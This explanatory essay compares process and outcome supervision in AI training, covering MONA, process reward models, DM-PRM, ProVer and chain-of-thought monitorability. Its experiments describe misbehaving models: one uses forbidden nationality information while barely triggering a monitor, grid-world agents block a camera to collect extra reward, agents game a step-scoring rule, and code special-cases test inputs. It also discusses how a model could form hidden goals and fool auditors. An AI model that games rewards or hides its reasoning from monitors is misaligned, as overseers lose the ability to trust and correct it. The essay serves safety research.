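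In the loan-review experiment, the model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The model given ordinary training was more accurate than should have been possible without knowing the nationality, yet it almost never triggered the monitor. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, this model's performance fell sharply, but the MONA model's did not. The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without knowing the nationality.

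An agent in a small grid world earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole, minus 0.01 per move. The episode was meant to end after one box, when a camera detected it falling. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole, but the fully myopic agent didn't. If the approval signal was noisy, however, the agent needed a somewhat longer planning horizon to do the task well, which made blocking the camera more likely.

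These results support the argument in the cases its supporters had in mind. They also show that step-level rewards alone don't prevent cheating, since the agents that cheated received them too.

The source of the approval matters just as much. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision that a frozen copy of the model went on to make. Nationality then affected the decisions again, even with myopic training. They conclude that approval should depend on whether an action seems good to the overseer rather than on its observed consequences. This standard rules out several automatic ways of labelling steps and makes many PRMs a form of outcome supervision. Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels, for example, come from final answers.

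### What myopic training leaves unsolved

MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such tricks are usually easier to notice than a plan spread over several steps, and advise developers to make each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately.

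A model might also acquire bad goals that the reward never encouraged. Steven Byrnes argues this in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, which critiques the writer Holden Karnofsky's version of the idea. In that version, training signals never depend on the real-world consequences of the AI's actions. Byrnes accepts that this avoids reinforcing successful attempts to gain money or influence. But suppose the AI thinks unobserved for five hours and then proposes an email. Training rewards it for thinking well about what the auditor will approve, which requires it to understand its situation and plan. In the process, it could develop preferences about events beyond the audit. Training would not correct these preferences as long as they led to proposals that auditors liked, and the first bad proposal might do irreversible harm.

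The experiments above are evidence that removing an incentive removes the behaviour it was producing. They can't settle whether a capable model trained that way would be trustworthy in general, because they measured only what a particular reward reinforces in simple tasks.

### Does the safer method also perform better?

An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up by using a safer method. Lightman and colleagues worry that this loss discourages adoption, but report that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, because their PRM solved more problems than their ORM. They add that nobody knows how far this result extends beyond mathematics. The result also comes from using the reward models to choose among sampled solutions, where the safety argument hardly applies.

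Uesato and colleagues compared three ways of training a generator. In the first, they sampled 96 candidates for each step, kept the one the PRM scored highest, and continued from there for up to 15 steps. They then fine-tuned the generator on the resulting solutions and repeated the cycle for up to five rounds. Each step counted as a separate episode, so a step got no credit for later results, which is close to what MONA requires. The other two methods selected whole solutions, keeping either those with correct answers or those the ORM scored highest.

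| Further training of the fine-tuned generator | Wrong answers, greedy | Wrong answers, weighted vote | Trace error, weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| On correct final answers | 35.0% | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| On ORM scores | 31.2% | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| On PRM scores | 34.4% | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on PRM scores worked about as well as training on final answers when the model produced a single greedy solution, and somewhat better with a weighted vote. It was no better than training on ORM scores, and the trace errors were too close to rank the two. The alignment tax on grade-school problems was therefore roughly zero. The PRM was initialized from the ORM's parameters, so this test may understate the difference between process and outcome supervision.

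Whether MONA reduces performance depends on what one counts as performance. Its models earned less of the reward they were training on, almost by definition, but wrote better programs. Performance would actually suffer if an overseer failed to recognise good strategies. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. An agent that needed human approval for each move would probably not have learned it. In January 2025 the team advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because the risks it addresses were still limited.

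Byrnes expects the tax to be zero or negative for weak systems and very high for systems that could transform the economy. An agent under this kind of training is rewarded only for how its next step looks to an auditor, not for whether its project succeeds. If a good next step depends on months of context, the auditor needs that context too, and an audit could take as much work as the project. Stuhlmüller and Byun are more hopeful but share part of the concern. Ought concedes that end-to-end training can almost always do better on any one metric, and that end-to-end systems for vision and language outperformed structured ones.

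### Step rewards in large-scale training

Developers of reasoning models at first relied mainly on rewarding outcomes, as Stuhlmüller and Byun had feared. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained their model mainly with rewards for correct final answers. They had tried PRMs and gave three reasons for abandoning them. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, judging whether an intermediate step is correct is hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a learned PRM leads to reward hacking, so it has to be retrained, which complicates the whole process. They still considered PRMs useful for ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

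In 2026, step rewards came back into use for training agents, which act over many turns. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the agent attempt the same task several times and gives every step in an attempt the same credit, based on how that attempt's result compares with the group's average. When a fifty-step attempt fails, the reward does not distinguish useful steps from useless ones, and when every attempt fails, the comparison provides no information about the task.

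Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, fill this gap with a method called DM-PRM. They use a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities, and ask it whether each step made progress. The credit for step k of attempt i is

c_{i,k} = (p_{i,k} − μ) / max(σ, 0.1),

where p is the model's probability of "yes", and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all steps of all attempts at the task. If the mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation 0.2, a step with a probability of 0.8 gets a credit of 2.5, and one with 0.1 gets −1. Training adds a multiple of this credit to the GRPO credit.

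With a 1.5-billion-parameter agent, success on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, rose from 66.3% to 90.0% in rooms seen during training and from 63.7% to 92.9% in new rooms. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, it rose from 59.1% to 72.2%. The scores helped most at the start, when every attempt failed on 9 of the first 16 household tasks and 14 of the first 16 shopping tasks.

Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trust the judge less. Their method, ProVer, works in three stages:

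1. A language model compares successful and failed attempts and picks out a short segment of a successful one that may have made the difference.
2. The current agent restarts several times from just before the segment and several times from just after it.
3. If it succeeds more often from the later point, training adds a multiple of the difference to the credit for that segment.

ProVer improved on GRPO by a relative 9.91% for a 2-billion-parameter agent and 7.12% for a 4-billion-parameter agent, averaged over ALFWorld, WebShop and a search task. It also beat a version of GRPO that used the same number of extra attempts for ordinary training.

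DM-PRM and ProVer were both designed to improve credit assignment, and neither fully meets the conditions of the safety argument. DM-PRM partly meets them, because its added credit doesn't take later steps into account. But its judge is told whether the attempt succeeded, and the ordinary outcome reward remains in place. ProVer's extra credit is a difference in outcomes. If an agent found a way to make the environment falsely report success, DM-PRM would leave the existing reward for this intact, and ProVer would probably increase it, since reported success would be more frequent after the tampering than before. These results show that feedback on steps can speed up learning, but they don't show that the safer form of it has no drawbacks.

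*Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls it an open challenge to train models to produce both correct answers and sound reasoning.

### A step score is also a proxy

Critics of outcome rewards argue that a capable system will exploit an imperfect measure, but a process reward model (PRM), which learns to score steps, is also imperfect. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that PRMs bring back the vulnerability to gaming that developers removed when they replaced learned outcome judges with automatic checks. For this reason, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* lists using PRMs in reinforcement learning as an unsolved problem. *VeriGate* (2026) tries to add step scores while keeping the reliability of checked outcomes.

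Fan and colleagues observed two forms of the problem. In one experiment they replaced the decision model with a simple rule that gave a step 0 if it was invalid, had no effect or repeated an earlier step with the same result, and 1 otherwise. The agent learned to look around, examine objects and check what it was carrying, which satisfied the rule but didn't advance the task. After 60 rounds of training it solved 11.4% of tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for GRPO alone and 72.1% with the decision model's scores. Each figure comes from a single run.

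In the other case, the scores were sensible. An untrained shopping agent usually buys the wrong product, so its purchases scored low and its searches scored high. Each step was compared with the average of all steps, so the agent learned to browse more and buy less, even though no task can succeed without a purchase. The team fixed this by comparing purchases only with purchases and searches only with searches. They report that the agents did not game the decision model, which is encouraging, but a larger agent or longer training would be a harder test.

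One reply is to check steps with a program where possible. Pronesti, Belz and Hou propose this in *Beyond Outcome Verification* because learned judges of reasoning are open to bias and reward hacking. A proof checker such as Lean is the ideal case. But an exact check helps only if it tests what matters, and the rule that Fan and colleagues tried was also exact. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) raises a related concern that scoring an agent's individual tool calls can miss broader progress and may even make training worse.

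Another reply is to tie the scores to outcomes, as ProVer does. This limits the damage from a mistaken judge but restores the incentive that process supervision was supposed to remove, so a developer must decide which measure is easier to corrupt. Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure exists, and process feedback elsewhere. A mathematics problem with a hidden answer key gives a model little to tamper with, so DeepSeek's choice was reasonable there, at least if only the answer matters. The same reasoning doesn't apply to an assistant that can influence the people who rate it.

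This objection narrows the incentive argument but doesn't refute it. If the two conditions hold, step rewards prevent a model from earning a reward now for an action that makes its judge easier to fool later, although the model may still be able to fool the judge.

### Training on reasoning that overseers want to read

The other main objection is that directly rewarding or penalising a model's chain of thought during training may make it a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that overseers can learn a good deal about a model's intentions by reading its reasoning, but that this opportunity is fragile. They ask developers to consider this risk when making decisions about training.

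OpenAI took a similar position when it released o1 in 2024, saying it could not train policy compliance or user preferences into the chain of thought if it wanted to use that text for monitoring. In 2025 its researchers advised other developers not to strongly and directly optimise the reasoning of frontier models.

The case that Lightman and colleagues make for rewarding steps conflicts with using the chain of thought to monitor a model. They want training to reward a chain of thought that people endorse, but a monitor needs it to reveal any reasoning that people would not endorse. If every step is rewarded for looking sound, a step that looks sound is weaker evidence that the model is behaving well.

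The loan experiment gives the concern some support, since the monitor found almost nothing wrong with text from a model that was using the forbidden information. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using weak antibiotics, which leave resistant bacteria alive. Yet their experiment doesn't show that the monitor's penalty caused the problem. In one run they accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the model behaved in much the same way. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. The reward for accurate decisions was enough to make it use the information anyway, which suggests that reasoning can be uninformative even when it isn't scored. Korbak and colleagues also warn that large-scale training on outcomes could make reasoning harder to read.

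The two positions are easier to reconcile if we separate actions from the reasoning behind them. The tampering argument requires that an action's reward not depend on its later effects, but it doesn't require anyone to score the reasoning that led to the action. In the version Byrnes discusses, the five hours of thought before the email could go unscored. A developer could therefore reward proposed actions based on human foresight and use the chain of thought for monitoring, which might reveal the hidden aims Byrnes worries about. Stuhlmüller and Byun's version is harder to reconcile this way because they want people to supervise the reasoning steps directly.

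A similar division is possible in mathematics, where a model can work in a private chain of thought and then write out a solution for the reader. Training can score only the steps of the written solution, which ought to be correct and clear. This gives up some of the precise feedback that made PRMs attractive, since the first mistake may occur in the private working.

The separation isn't perfect. DM-PRM's judge, for example, sees only actions and their results, but the credit applies to everything the agent wrote in that turn, including any reasoning. Rewarding an action therefore also affects the reasoning that preceded it, and nobody has shown how much of this indirect pressure it takes to make a chain of thought less useful to a monitor.

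Using a PRM only to select among finished solutions puts no training pressure on the generator, as long as the selected solutions don't become training data. Uesato and colleagues, by contrast, trained their generator by selecting the steps that scored best and fine-tuning on them.
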